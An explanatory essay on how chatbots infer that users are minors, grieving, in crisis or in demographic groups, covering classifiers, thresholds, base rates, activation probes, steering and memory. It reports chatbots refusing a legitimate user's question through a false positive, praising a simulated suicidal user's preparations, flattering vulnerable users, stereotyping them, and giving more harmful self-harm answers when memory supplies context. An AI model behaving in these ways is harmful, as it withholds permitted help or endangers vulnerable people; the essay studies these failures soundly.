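# Chatbots that infer a user's vulnerability or group membership and adapt their behavior

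## What does it mean for a chatbot to infer that a user is vulnerable?

Some chatbots infer from the conversation, and sometimes from how and when a person uses the account, that the user is probably a child, grieving, or close to a crisis, and they change their replies accordingly. Developers do this mainly to protect users, because an answer that suits a healthy adult can be a bad one for a thirteen-year-old or for someone who has stopped eating. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both do some version of this. The inferences are sometimes wrong, and a user may never learn that the chatbot has made one.

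Suppose a user writes to a chatbot at 3:10 a.m., "My husband died five weeks ago and I still can't sleep. Is it normal to be awake at this hour every night?" The user has said only that their husband died and that they are sleeping badly. A system might also guess that the user is a woman, over sixty, alone in the house, depressed, or thinking about suicide. If it makes none of these guesses, it can answer the question by discussing grief and sleep. If it infers a suicide risk, it may reply more gently, ask whether anyone is with them, give a helpline number, and later refuse to say how many sleeping tablets are safe. That inference could be right, but the user could also be a night-shift nurse whose sister is asleep in the next room and who needed to know about the tablets.

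### Statements, guesses and risk

A user discloses an attribute, such as an age or a diagnosis, by stating it. A system infers an attribute when it concludes something about a user that the user has not stated. Anthropic works with both when it enforces its rule that users of Claude.ai must be adults. If someone mentions in conversation that they are under 18, a classifier (a small AI model that scans conversations for one kind of content) flags this disclosure for review, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. Anthropic has also described work on a classifier that would infer from subtler signs that a user is under 18.

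A chatbot's inference about a user can conflict with what the user discloses. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can move an account into its teenage version if it estimates that the user is under 18, even if the user gave an adult date of birth. Disclosure also does not guarantee a suitable answer. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared the safety scores that an automated evaluator gave with and without knowledge of the user's circumstances. Scores were lower when the evaluator knew the circumstances, especially for highly vulnerable users, and adding realistic disclosures to the user's message closed only a little of the gap.

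From here on, vulnerability means a raised risk of harm from an interaction, not the harm itself. The risk may come from a passing state, such as grief or a crisis, or from a lasting characteristic, such as age or disability. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Who's in Charge?*. They analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations to find ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and they counted vulnerability as an "amplifying factor" that may make such distortion more likely.

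Temporary states and lasting characteristics require different evidence. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured them separately in conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. The study coded each user message as externally triggered distress, internal distress, help-seeking, expression of a significant belief, or not vulnerable, and used questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness to measure the person's ongoing risk. The 3 a.m. message would count as externally triggered distress, or perhaps help-seeking, but its two sentences don't reveal the writer's depression score. A severely depressed person can send a message that shows no vulnerability, such as a request for a pasta recipe. The difference also affects how long a label should last. A conclusion about grief or crisis becomes outdated, and a system that stores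 it as a trait will still treat the widow as fragile when she is planning a holiday.

Group membership is even less direct evidence of an individual's actual risk. Widowed people may face some raised risk on average, but a particular widow's risk could be higher or lower than that average. What a person wants from the conversation also matters. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored chatbots' replies to simulated users from 1 (no concerning behavior) to 10 (clearly harmful). Users with a mental-health vulnerability received worse replies than control users, so group membership was informative. But the effect of a given vulnerability depended on the user's intent, such as relying on the chatbot emotionally or asking for permission to do something risky. Because the scores measure chatbots' behavior towards simulated users and not harm to real people,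 they cannot rank groups by danger. They are still evidence against any policy that judges how dangerous a conversation is by the user's group alone.

### From signal to changed answer

The process has four steps.

1. The system gathers signals. For the widow these are her words, the hour, and possibly earlier conversations.
2. It turns the signals into a score, an estimate of how likely it is that she belongs to some category, say "at risk of suicide". The score might be 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.
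3. It compares the score with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 nothing happens; at 0.1 the system flags her.
4. It changes its behavior towards her in whatever way the developer has attached to that flag.

A chatbot can infer vulnerability from signals spread across several messages or conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that a separate model writes and that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and restricts them to serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. An ordinary-looking question can get a more cautious answer because of something the user wrote in an earlier conversation.

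In setting the threshold, a developer chooses which mistake to prefer, and data alone can't settle that choice. Anthropic shows a banner with helplines when a conversation touches on suicide, self-harm or distress, and it states in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that it would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone. That is easy to defend for a banner, which the user can dismiss for about two hours. It would be much harder to defend if the same threshold triggered a refusal or a call to the user's family. *TherapyProbe* (2026), a study of failures in mental health chatbots, recommends lower thresholds for users whose history suggests elevated risk. A developer can also decide in advance to treat uncertain cases as positive. OpenAI does this with age, defaulting to the safer experience for users it cannot place confidently (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026).

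Failure at any step can look the same to the user. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports conversations between a real companion chatbot and a language model playing a suicidal widow. Over twenty turns, the simulated user described preparations for her death. The chatbot answered warmly and praised the preparations, but never named the plan or offered a crisis resource. It may be that no risk score ever rose, or that one did but the developer hadn't set it to trigger anything. We can't tell which from the transcript, though the two problems would need quite different fixes. In another of the study's conversations, a filter interrupted at turn 18, but at turn 19 the conversation resumed where it had left off.

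### Two places where the inference happens

The inference can happen in a classifier that runs beside the chatbot. Anthropic's banner comes from such a system and not from Claude, so in principle a helpline number can appear next to a reply in which Claude treats the message as routine. A classifier's output can also determine which model or set of rules handles the message, which is known as routing, or it can be added to the conversation itself. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a published copy of the instructions that the company places before every conversation, tells the model to expect reminders from Anthropic when a classifier is triggered.

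The inference can also happen in the language model itself, which forms something like an impression of the user as it produces a reply. Developers train for this deliberately. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to teach the model to recognize distress, and Anthropic instructs Claude to keep a conversation age-appropriate if it "suspects" that the user is a minor. A model may also adjust to cues about the user without being instructed to, which is called implicit personalization.

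An inference that a user is vulnerable is easier to check when it comes from a separate classifier than when the chatbot's own model forms an impression. A classifier produces a score that its developer can log, test against known cases and compare with a chosen threshold. A model's impression usually has no separate score or fixed threshold, only written guidance. For example, in the document that sets out Claude's intended character, Anthropic tells Claude to respond to strong signs that a user is a minor but to avoid "unfounded assumptions" based on inconclusive ones. Outsiders can't look up how strong the signs must be, and the standard may vary from one conversation to the next.

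### What the label changes

The mildest adaptation is a change in the chatbot's tone. Chu and colleagues sorted chatbot replies by whether they asked a question, showed care, validated a feeling, gave practical help, agreed with a belief, or pushed back and referred the user elsewhere. A chatbot can shift between these while still answering the same question. A restricted mode goes further and removes topics, features or styles of answer for users placed in a group, such as romantic role play for presumed minors. Restrictions can also be narrower. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Anthropic tells Claude to give no specific numbers or plans for diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation. If a user mentions distress and then asks about medications or tall buildings, Claude is told to withhold the information and talk about the distress.

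The same instructions forbid Claude from naming a diagnosis that the person has not disclosed, with good reason, since a chatbot cannot examine anyone. As a result, Claude may change its behavior toward a user without ever telling them the label that prompted the change.

A chatbot can also refer the user to a helpline, a doctor or a friend, and some systems alert other people directly. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate someone for OpenAI to notify. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and trained staff review the case before OpenAI sends anything. The contact learns that self-harm came up in a worrying way but gets no transcript. For teenagers, the alert can go to a parent. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction*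 (2025) says the company may involve the police in a rare emergency if it cannot reach a parent.

A developer can also change what it trains the chatbot to achieve. Nobody can observe a user's wellbeing directly, so companies use a wellbeing proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a rating or a time-use figure that they train or steer a chatbot to improve. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the usual proxies are poor. In standard training, raters compare replies within a single session, and the chatbot learns to give the kind they prefer. But what a user likes at the time may not serve them later. Sharma and colleagues found evidence of this in user feedback, where conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up ratings at above the baseline rate. A warm conversation at three every night would probably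 do well on ratings and time spent, even if the widow still wasn't sleeping well by the summer.

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode that they train and evaluate on how users fare later. The evidence could come from follow-up questions days or weeks afterwards, from established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, or from comparing whole conversations by how much users regret them. One objection is paternalism, since somebody has to decide what counts as doing well. They answer that the user picks the mode, sees a short reason whenever the chatbot pushes back, and can overrule it, though they concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. Another problem seems to me harder to avoid. The proposed mode would look for rising distress, repeated requests for reassurance and disrupted sleep, so pursuing this better objective would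 require the chatbot to infer more about its users.

### Counting the mistakes

A system that classifies users as in or out of a group can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a user the system wrongly places in the group, like the nurse who gets a refusal. A false negative is a group member the system misses, like the simulated widow with the companion chatbot. Sensitivity is the share of group members that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-members that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging users flags more members and more non-members, so sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down.

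Neither figure gives the chance that a flagged user really belongs to the group. That chance is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all users who belong. For a rough base rate, Sharma and colleagues found evidence of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 interactions. Their figure counts conversations, not people, and comes from automated ratings that have errors of their own, but it will do for an illustration. Take 300,000 users, of whom 1,000 are severely vulnerable, and an invented classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

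| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) |
| Not vulnerable | 2,990 (false positives) | 296,010 (true negatives) |

The classifier flags 3,890 people, of whom 900 are severely vulnerable, a positive predictive value of 23%. The other 2,990 are false positives, even though the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of users who are not severely vulnerable. If its specificity were 95% instead of 99%, the positive predictive value would drop to about 6%. On a service for bereaved people where one user in ten was severely vulnerable, about 91% of the users flagged by the original classifier would be severely vulnerable.

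## Why can one way of answering everyone fail some users?

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to be good for people, so it surveys users every month about how they are doing and trains the chatbot to raise the average. The chatbot learns to suggest breaks from the screen and to encourage lonely people to see a friend or join a club. Most users do a little better, and the average goes up. But a woman whose illness keeps her housebound gets the same suggestions. She can't join a club, and her friends are all online, so encouraging her to leave her laptop pushes her away from them. If one in two hundred users is housebound, their losses barely change the average, and the update looks successful to the developer.

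The survey may be perfectly accurate. The trouble is in the averaging, which *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes by separating a reply's average effect on all users, E[L], from its average effect on users with some characteristic c, E[L | C = c]. The overall figure is the group figures weighted by size:

E[L] = Σ P(C = c) × E[L | C = c]

A small P(C = c) lets a group do badly while E[L] rises.

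Training on people's preferences can hide the harm even more completely, because raters usually pick the better of two replies without recording how much better it is. The same paper cites Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), who found that if raters differ in ways the training data leaves out, averaging over them amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives. If nine raters slightly prefer the reply about joining a club and the housebound rater finds it hurtful, the reply wins nine to one, even if it drives her to despair. An average of wellbeing scores would at least reflect a harm that large.

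*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) found a related effect in models trained for empathy on a mix of simulated users, some of whom wanted validation and others reflection or analysis. During training, the model's endorsement of the users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 0.71 to 0.92, as scored by an automated judge. The paper attributes this rise to the mix of users. A user's opening message poorly predicted what they wanted (a balanced accuracy of 0.63, where 1 is perfect), so the model learned to answer everyone in much the same way.

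A better wellbeing proxy can still miss harm to a small group of users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes tuning a chatbot to a mixture of user behaviors, weighted so that keeping people on the service earns no reward by itself. The researchers would have stopped their live trial if distress or complaints had risen, but a rise confined to one user in two hundred could go unnoticed unless someone counted those users separately. The developer has to know who those users are to count them separately or answer them differently.

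This is the basic case for tailoring, and it applies equally to autistic users who get social advice written for everyone else. The gain over a single policy depends on how often the system misclassifies people, and a later section gives the numbers. Tailoring can also be done without guessing. The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) suggests letting users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. But a housebound user could pick "coach" and still get the advice about the club, unless she also thought to mention her illness.

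### The same advice, scored for different people

*Safe for Whom?* tested how much the safety of ordinary advice depends on a user's circumstances. For each of eight themes, such as debt or diet, the researchers asked professionals to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. These professionals had postgraduate degrees and reported experience in healthcare or financial advice. They described each client using 14 factors, including income, health, family and social network. The researchers kept three profiles for each vulnerability level in each theme.

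The researchers then put general questions, modeled on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without any personal details. The rater was another model, OpenAI's o3. It scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a specific profile. GPT-5's average scores were:

| Topic | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
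|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Health | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |

The other two models showed a similar pattern, with a drop of about two points for highly vulnerable users.

One of the profiles is of a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym, and the answer was standard advice to eat a bit less, weigh yourself once or twice a week, and measure your waist. Those habits could trigger a relapse for her. A suggestion that people with a history of disordered eating see a professional came only at the very end of the answer.

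The paper's other example is less convincing. It faults a model for telling a gig worker with $3,500 of credit card debt to put a small inheritance into savings, when the debt costs him far more than the savings would earn. But in the same answer, the model next told him to pay off any debt charging more than about 7–8% interest.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. The researchers told o3, when it scored with a profile, that highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than the other rules implied, and low-vulnerability users a point higher. Up to half of the two-point drop could therefore come from the instructions. The researchers did not check the scores against human experts. They advise caution about exact magnitudes but stand by the direction, which the anorexia case makes believable even without scores.

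To test whether users could close the gap by explaining their situation, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the user's profile to each question. They chose the facts either by what professionals considered most relevant or by what regular chatbot users said they would mention. The choice made no significant difference, since the two groups picked nearly the same facts. With the five most relevant facts, the gap for highly vulnerable users shrank by half or more in finance (from 1.86 points to 0.75 for GPT-5) and by over a third in health (from 2.22 to 1.44 for Claude). The paper calls this impact minimal, which understates it. Still, a gap remained, and five relevant facts is a lot to expect from someone typing a quick question.

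*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) found that models failed to adapt their answers safely even when given the user's profile, so missing information is only part of the problem. Prompting them to reason about the user first made their answers safer with little loss of helpfulness, but most models remained inadequate. The paper suggests that when users give no profile, a model could infer their background from earlier chats.

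### Which users get the worst replies?

A single answer can't show how a conversation goes wrong over time. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, simulated conversations of up to ten turns. They crossed five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, meaning a strong fear of abandonment) with six intents. A user might want:

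- agreement with a distorted belief
- permission for, or help with, something risky
- reassurance that makes it easier to avoid a problem
- an exclusive emotional bond with the chatbot
- agreement that the symptoms are nothing serious
- admiration for suffering or an extreme state of mind

A Claude model played each of the 30 resulting users in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations in all. Another Claude model rated the chatbots from 1 to 10, where 10 was the most harmful. The control users were simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six intents, and they got better replies.

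Scores were worst for users with psychosis and mania and best for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Chatbots behaved worst when users sought admiration, an exclusive bond or help with something risky, and least badly when users sought reassurance. The paper highlights users with depression, mania or psychosis who romanticized their condition, played it down or relied on the chatbot emotionally. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally fared well, except when they sought to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with a risky plan.

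Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute the pattern to supportive replies that reinforce the user's particular problem. Agreeing with someone's reading of events is usually harmless, but it can strengthen a paranoid person's conviction that the neighbors are sending signals. As with the housebound woman, a reply that suits most people harms this user.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the best possible score, without being given any user's profile. This complicates the case for tailoring because it suggests that one model can avoid these failures across very different users, presumably by responding to what each of them writes. The next best model, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. Because Claude models had also played the users and rated the replies, the researchers repeated Claude's test with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude scored 1.9. However, a low score means only that the rater saw little to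 worry about, and a harmless reply may still not help the user much.

### How far can simulated users be trusted?

The researchers instructed the simulated users to provoke failures, so the scores don't measure how often real people run into them. To check the rating model, 27 doctors scored a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.49 and with each other's at only 0.41. The model's ratings matched a doctor's about as well as another doctor's would, partly because the doctors disagreed so much. One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, which funded the doctors' ratings and makes Copilot, a chatbot the audit did not include.

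The doctors rated 80% of the simulated messages they reviewed as plausible or genuine. *VERA-MH* (2026), another mental health test that uses simulated users, warns against relying on such ratings because it is unclear what a realistic message should be compared with. Clinicians know therapy transcripts best, but people are usually more direct with chatbots than in therapy. Simulated users may also reproduce stereotypes, especially of people who belong to several groups. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) adds that misrepresenting people in this way can lead a study to invalid conclusions. A language model's portrayal of a person with psychosis may not resemble a real patient, so a chatbot's failure with the simulated user may not carry over to patients.

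Comparisons between simulated groups have another weakness, which *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) treats as confounding. Changing "depression" to "mania" in a simulated user's instructions might also change the age, education or bluntness of the person the model portrays. A difference in the chatbot's replies could then come from any of those traits rather than from the diagnosis.

Simulated users also give more positive feedback than real people do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found this uniformly when it compared 451 real people with 31 simulators on the same tasks. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. A developer who tested a new policy on simulated housebound users might therefore get approval that real ones wouldn't give. And since simulated users can't relapse, sleep better or lose touch with a friend, their scores don't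 measure what happens to people afterwards.

### What happens in real conversations?

Chu and colleagues studied about 47,000 turns of conversation with real users rather than simulated ones. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated transcripts, and 110 participants in a separate study talked weekly to GPT-4.1 for four weeks. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would explain observed behavior, to estimate how likely each kind of reply was for each kind of user message. They call these probabilities the chatbot's response policy. Overall, the estimates fit new conversations about as well as simple counts of the replies.

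When users expressed internal distress, such as feeling worthless, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to give practical help. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response. These differences partly reflect how the researchers obtained the conversations, since people choose which transcripts to donate.

Within its own conversations, GPT-4.1 became about eight percentage points less likely each week to answer internal distress with a follow-up question, and it more often set boundaries or referred people elsewhere. In an exploratory comparison, participants with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness were also 27 percentage points less likely to get a follow-up question when something external had upset them. GPT-4.1 ran with a minimal prompt meant to bring out its default behavior, so this difference probably came from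 how these people wrote or what they wrote about. If the finding holds up, a chatbot that nobody had set up to tailor its answers was already treating people at higher risk differently. The study did not measure whether the missing questions harmed them.

### When knowing more makes a model less safe

A single policy can fail people because the model knows too little about them, but giving it more information can make its answers to some requests more harmful. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ten fictional users with long chat histories about everyday matters such as work and hobbies. They connected five language models to memory systems that retrieved three relevant memories for each request, then made harmful requests in categories such as self-harm, abuse and crime. The average rate of harmful answers was between 15.8% and 243.7% higher than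 for the same models without memory, depending on the model and memory system.

Those percentages are relative. In the largest case, the share of requests to which DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers rose from 9% to about 31%. For self-harm requests alone, the share rose from 1% to between 20% and 40%, depending on the memory system.

The memories were harmless and contained no attempt to manipulate the model. Guo and colleagues argue that the memories supplied an innocent reason for the request. When the researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or depression, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. They also found that, in one model, adding memories moved the internal representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones.

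The team also reworded the requests to sound like each fictional user. The largest increase was for Deborah, who had lost family and close friends and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support. The lowest rate was for Evan, whose chats were mostly about daily routines. Two fictional users are weak evidence about bereavement, but Deborah is the sort of user tailoring should protect.

These results are compatible with *Safe for Whom?*, which asked whether ordinary advice suited the person receiving it. Guo and colleagues tested whether a model still refused requests it should refuse from anyone. A chatbot that remembers a widow's loss could give her better advice about sleep but also tell her too readily how many tablets are safe. The memory systems in the experiment had no special rules for vulnerable users, so the findings are evidence against giving a model personal context without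 telling it how to use it. They are less relevant to a system that flags someone in order to be more careful.

The researchers reduced harmful answers by having the system look for memories that might make a harmful request seem legitimate and, when it found any, remind the model not to use personal information as an excuse to answer. In tests with GPT-4o-mini and three memory systems, harmful answers fell by about 27% on average. With two of the memory systems, the model then gave fewer harmful answers than it had with no memory. With the third, it still gave slightly more, and its score on ordinary questions about the user's past fell by nearly a fifth.

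## Do language models form a picture of the user without being asked to?

A user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks a chatbot for the exchange rate with the dollar. If the chatbot answers in euros, it has treated the user as French, though the user never said so and no developer wrote a rule about it. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce the "user model", the information about a user that a language model carries while it writes. The paper argues that ordinary training encourages models to form one, because raters reward replies that suit the person asking, and a model gets better ratings if it registers who that person is. The user model is a pattern of numbers, and calling it a guess or a belief is shorthand.

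### How researchers read the picture

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which a series of layers updates before the model picks its next word. By the end of a conversation, the activations carry information about everything that came before, so they should include anything the model has extracted about the user.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to find it. They take activations from conversations where they already know the user's group, and they fit a list of weights w and a constant b for each group. For a new conversation with activations h, the probe computes

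score(group) = w(group) · h + b(group)

and picks the group with the highest score. (The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results.) An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a statement about the user is, given the model's predictions. Researchers add a phrase such as "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and look up the probability p of each possible next word. The surprisal of a word is −log p. With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. The group with the lowest surprisal is the model's best guess, but some group always comes out lowest, even when the model barely favors it. A probe can avoid this problem if researchers give it a "no information" class.

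### When a stereotype outweighs what the user said

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used both methods on three freely downloadable models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They covered 13 groups across four attributes:

- age (child, teenager, adult, older adult)
- gender (female, male, non-binary)
- race (Asian, Black, Hispanic, white)
- socio-economic status (high, low)

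The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, a simulated user said hello, sometimes stating an identity ("I am a 16-year-old"), and then made six requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some requests mentioned neutral items, such as bread, and others mentioned items stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. In the hardest conversations, the user stated one identity and then brought up items associated with another, as when a man asked about clothing design.

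When users stated an identity but otherwise kept to neutral topics, the models mostly retained that identity. After six requests, the stated socio-economic group still had the lowest surprisal in at least 99% of conversations on every model. The models retained gender least often, with the figure falling to 69% for Gemma.

When users didn't state their group, stereotypical items in the conversation considerably changed the models' picture of them. Gemma's probe picked "Asian" in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Yet when the simulated user asked, "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group, and for the other attributes the figure never exceeded 2%. Asking the chatbot directly would therefore almost always have missed the assumption, which appeared in less direct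 ways. When asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating an identity reduced stereotyping but did not always prevent it. For non-binary users, white users, and users of other races with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe picked the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. Llama was less affected, but its probe still assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Mentions of the stereotyped gender in Gemma's answers to indirect questions also rose by 8 to 26 percentage points.

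Oddly, in neutral conversations where users gave no age, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child". This may be a flaw in the probes, which the researchers trained only on introductions but applied several turns later. Either way, a developer who used such a probe to find minors would wrongly flag many adults as minors.

### Steering the model back

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the picture by editing the activations. They took the probe's weights for the group they wanted, multiplied them by a number N, and added the result to the activations at several layers:

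h′ = h + N × w(group)

This necessarily raises the probe's score for that group, because w · h′ equals w · h plus N times the squared length of w. Only an experiment can show whether the model's answers also change.

For users who had stated an identity, the answers did change. Despite the stereotypes, the stated group now had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in every conversation. The models also mentioned the stated group more often. But N must be chosen carefully, because as it grew, the answers referred to the user's group more and more, until they contained nothing else.

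Steering towards "no information" mostly failed for users who had stated nothing about themselves. Surprisal improved for some attributes, but the models mentioned the stereotyped group more often when answering indirect questions. One possible reason is that the probe had learned "no information" from bare greetings, and steering towards a bare greeting doesn't remove cues such as six requests about miso soup. The method therefore works best for users who have explained who they are, which many never do.

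### Do the probes find a picture or just words?

A probe may predict a user's traits accurately only because the user's wording reveals them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), an early study of this kind, trained probes for age, gender, education and socio-economic status on Llama 2, with published accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared these with the accuracies of a classifier that used no language model and only counted short sequences of words and letters, which scored 0.92 to 0.98. The role-played users' wording was enough to identify their traits, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether Llama 2 had formed a picture of those users.

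The miso soup result is harder to explain this way, because the 2025 probes had learned from introductions that mentioned no food or hobbies, so they couldn't simply have memorized which dishes go with which group. But they may still miss much of what happens in real use. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on explicit cues for Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on conversations with explicit cues, but 0.39 to 0.43 on conversations without planted cues. Probes trained on conversations without planted cues scored at least 0.70 on that kind of conversation.

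The "correct" answers in the second test were the model's own replies to multiple-choice questions about the user, not facts about real people. More than half of the material was prompts designed to get around safety rules, which are not typical chats. Still, the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on using planted cues to estimate everyday guessing about users.

Holmov and colleagues also found that their models' default picture was of a male, European, middle-income and emotionally neutral user, with low confidence in most of these traits. Editing a compressed version of Llama's picture of the user flipped its multiple-choice answers about that user 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random edit of the same size. In one example, changing the inferred income from middle to low led to cheaper travel suggestions.

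### Newer models and real conversations

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 experiment exactly on newer models. In the closest study, *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), Yan, Wu and Le drew on the same collection of cues. They tested five models, including Qwen3 and Phi-4, with 50 pairs of conversations for each of nine groups. The two conversations in a pair followed the same topics, but only one contained cues to the user's group. Both ended with a request for five films.

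Cues about the user's group significantly changed the recommendations for four to seven of the nine groups, depending on the model. Cues that the user was Black or a child affected the recommendations of all five models, while cues that the user was white affected none. An adult who asks about playground games because she teaches seven-year-olds might therefore be recommended children's films, even without an age-prediction system.

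Yan and colleagues also measured how far the cues moved the activations. For child cues, bigger movements went with bigger changes in the films, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.80 depending on the model and the measure. They then removed the direction of that movement while the model wrote its answer. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the operation is

h′ = h − (h · u) u

which leaves the rest of the activations alone. In tests on three of the models, this often suppressed the effect of the cues better than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. It also addresses the case where steering towards "no information" had failed. But when a conversation contained cues to two attributes, removing one without disturbing the other worked only for some models and attributes.

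Results are weaker in real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two collections totaling more than 34,000 conversations, whose participants had reported their own age, gender and other details. When asked to guess these details for one collection, the large model Kimi K2.6 beat a baseline of always naming the most common group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. For age, it scored 50.5, against the baseline's 52.8. Probes on two smaller models slightly beat the baseline in some layers.

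The researchers also added questions about salary, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each conversation. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommended salaries could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation, such as travel or job hunting, predicted the advice better than the person's demographics did.

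The two kinds of result can both be right. Few people bring up six stereotypical items in six consecutive messages, so the scripted experiments show what cues can do when many appear close together. The finding about topics is only partly reassuring for vulnerability, because bereavement and illness are topics as well as facts about a person. A model could answer a widow's later questions differently because the conversation has been about death, without representing her as a widow. She would get the same altered advice as if it had, but deleting an internal "widow" direction would not fix it.

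Llama 3.1 8B acted on its impression of the user even when that impression was wrong. Choi and colleagues inferred the impression from the model's behavior, for instance from whether it wrote the user's imaginary biography as a man's or a woman's. They also trained a second model to read the impression from Llama's activations. In real conversations, the second model's readings matched the gender that Llama's behavior revealed 73% of the time, but the user's actual gender only 61% of the time.

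### Guessing what a user needs

Most of this research concerns demographics. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, come closer to vulnerability by studying what models assume a user wants. They asked models for the three most likely descriptions of the person behind a message. For a message about the side effects of chemotherapy, a Qwen model gave a probability of 0.5 to someone seeking practical information, 0.3 to someone seeking emotional support, and 0.2 to someone worried about their appearance.

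When given posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the phrase "seeking validation" in more than a quarter of their descriptions. The assumption that these writers want validation may be mistaken. In a separate user study, people who imagined asking an AI and another person the same question expected more objective information from the AI.

Asking a model what it assumes about a user could prompt assumptions it would not otherwise have made. To check, Cheng and colleagues trained probes on the models' stated scores for user needs such as emotional support, then used the probes to steer the models' activations. This changed how readily the models flattered or agreed with users, mostly in the expected direction. Steering towards "seeking objectivity" had the opposite of the predicted effect, so a probe's label doesn't always describe what steering with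 it does. The experiment still links a model's assumptions about a user's emotional needs to the kind of answer it gives them.

### How memory carries the picture forward

A model's activations last no longer than the conversation, and chatting doesn't change its weights, so without memory, each new conversation starts from the model's default picture of the user. With memory, the chatbot writes a short note about the user, which the system saves and supplies in later conversations. The model then forms its picture of the user partly from that note.

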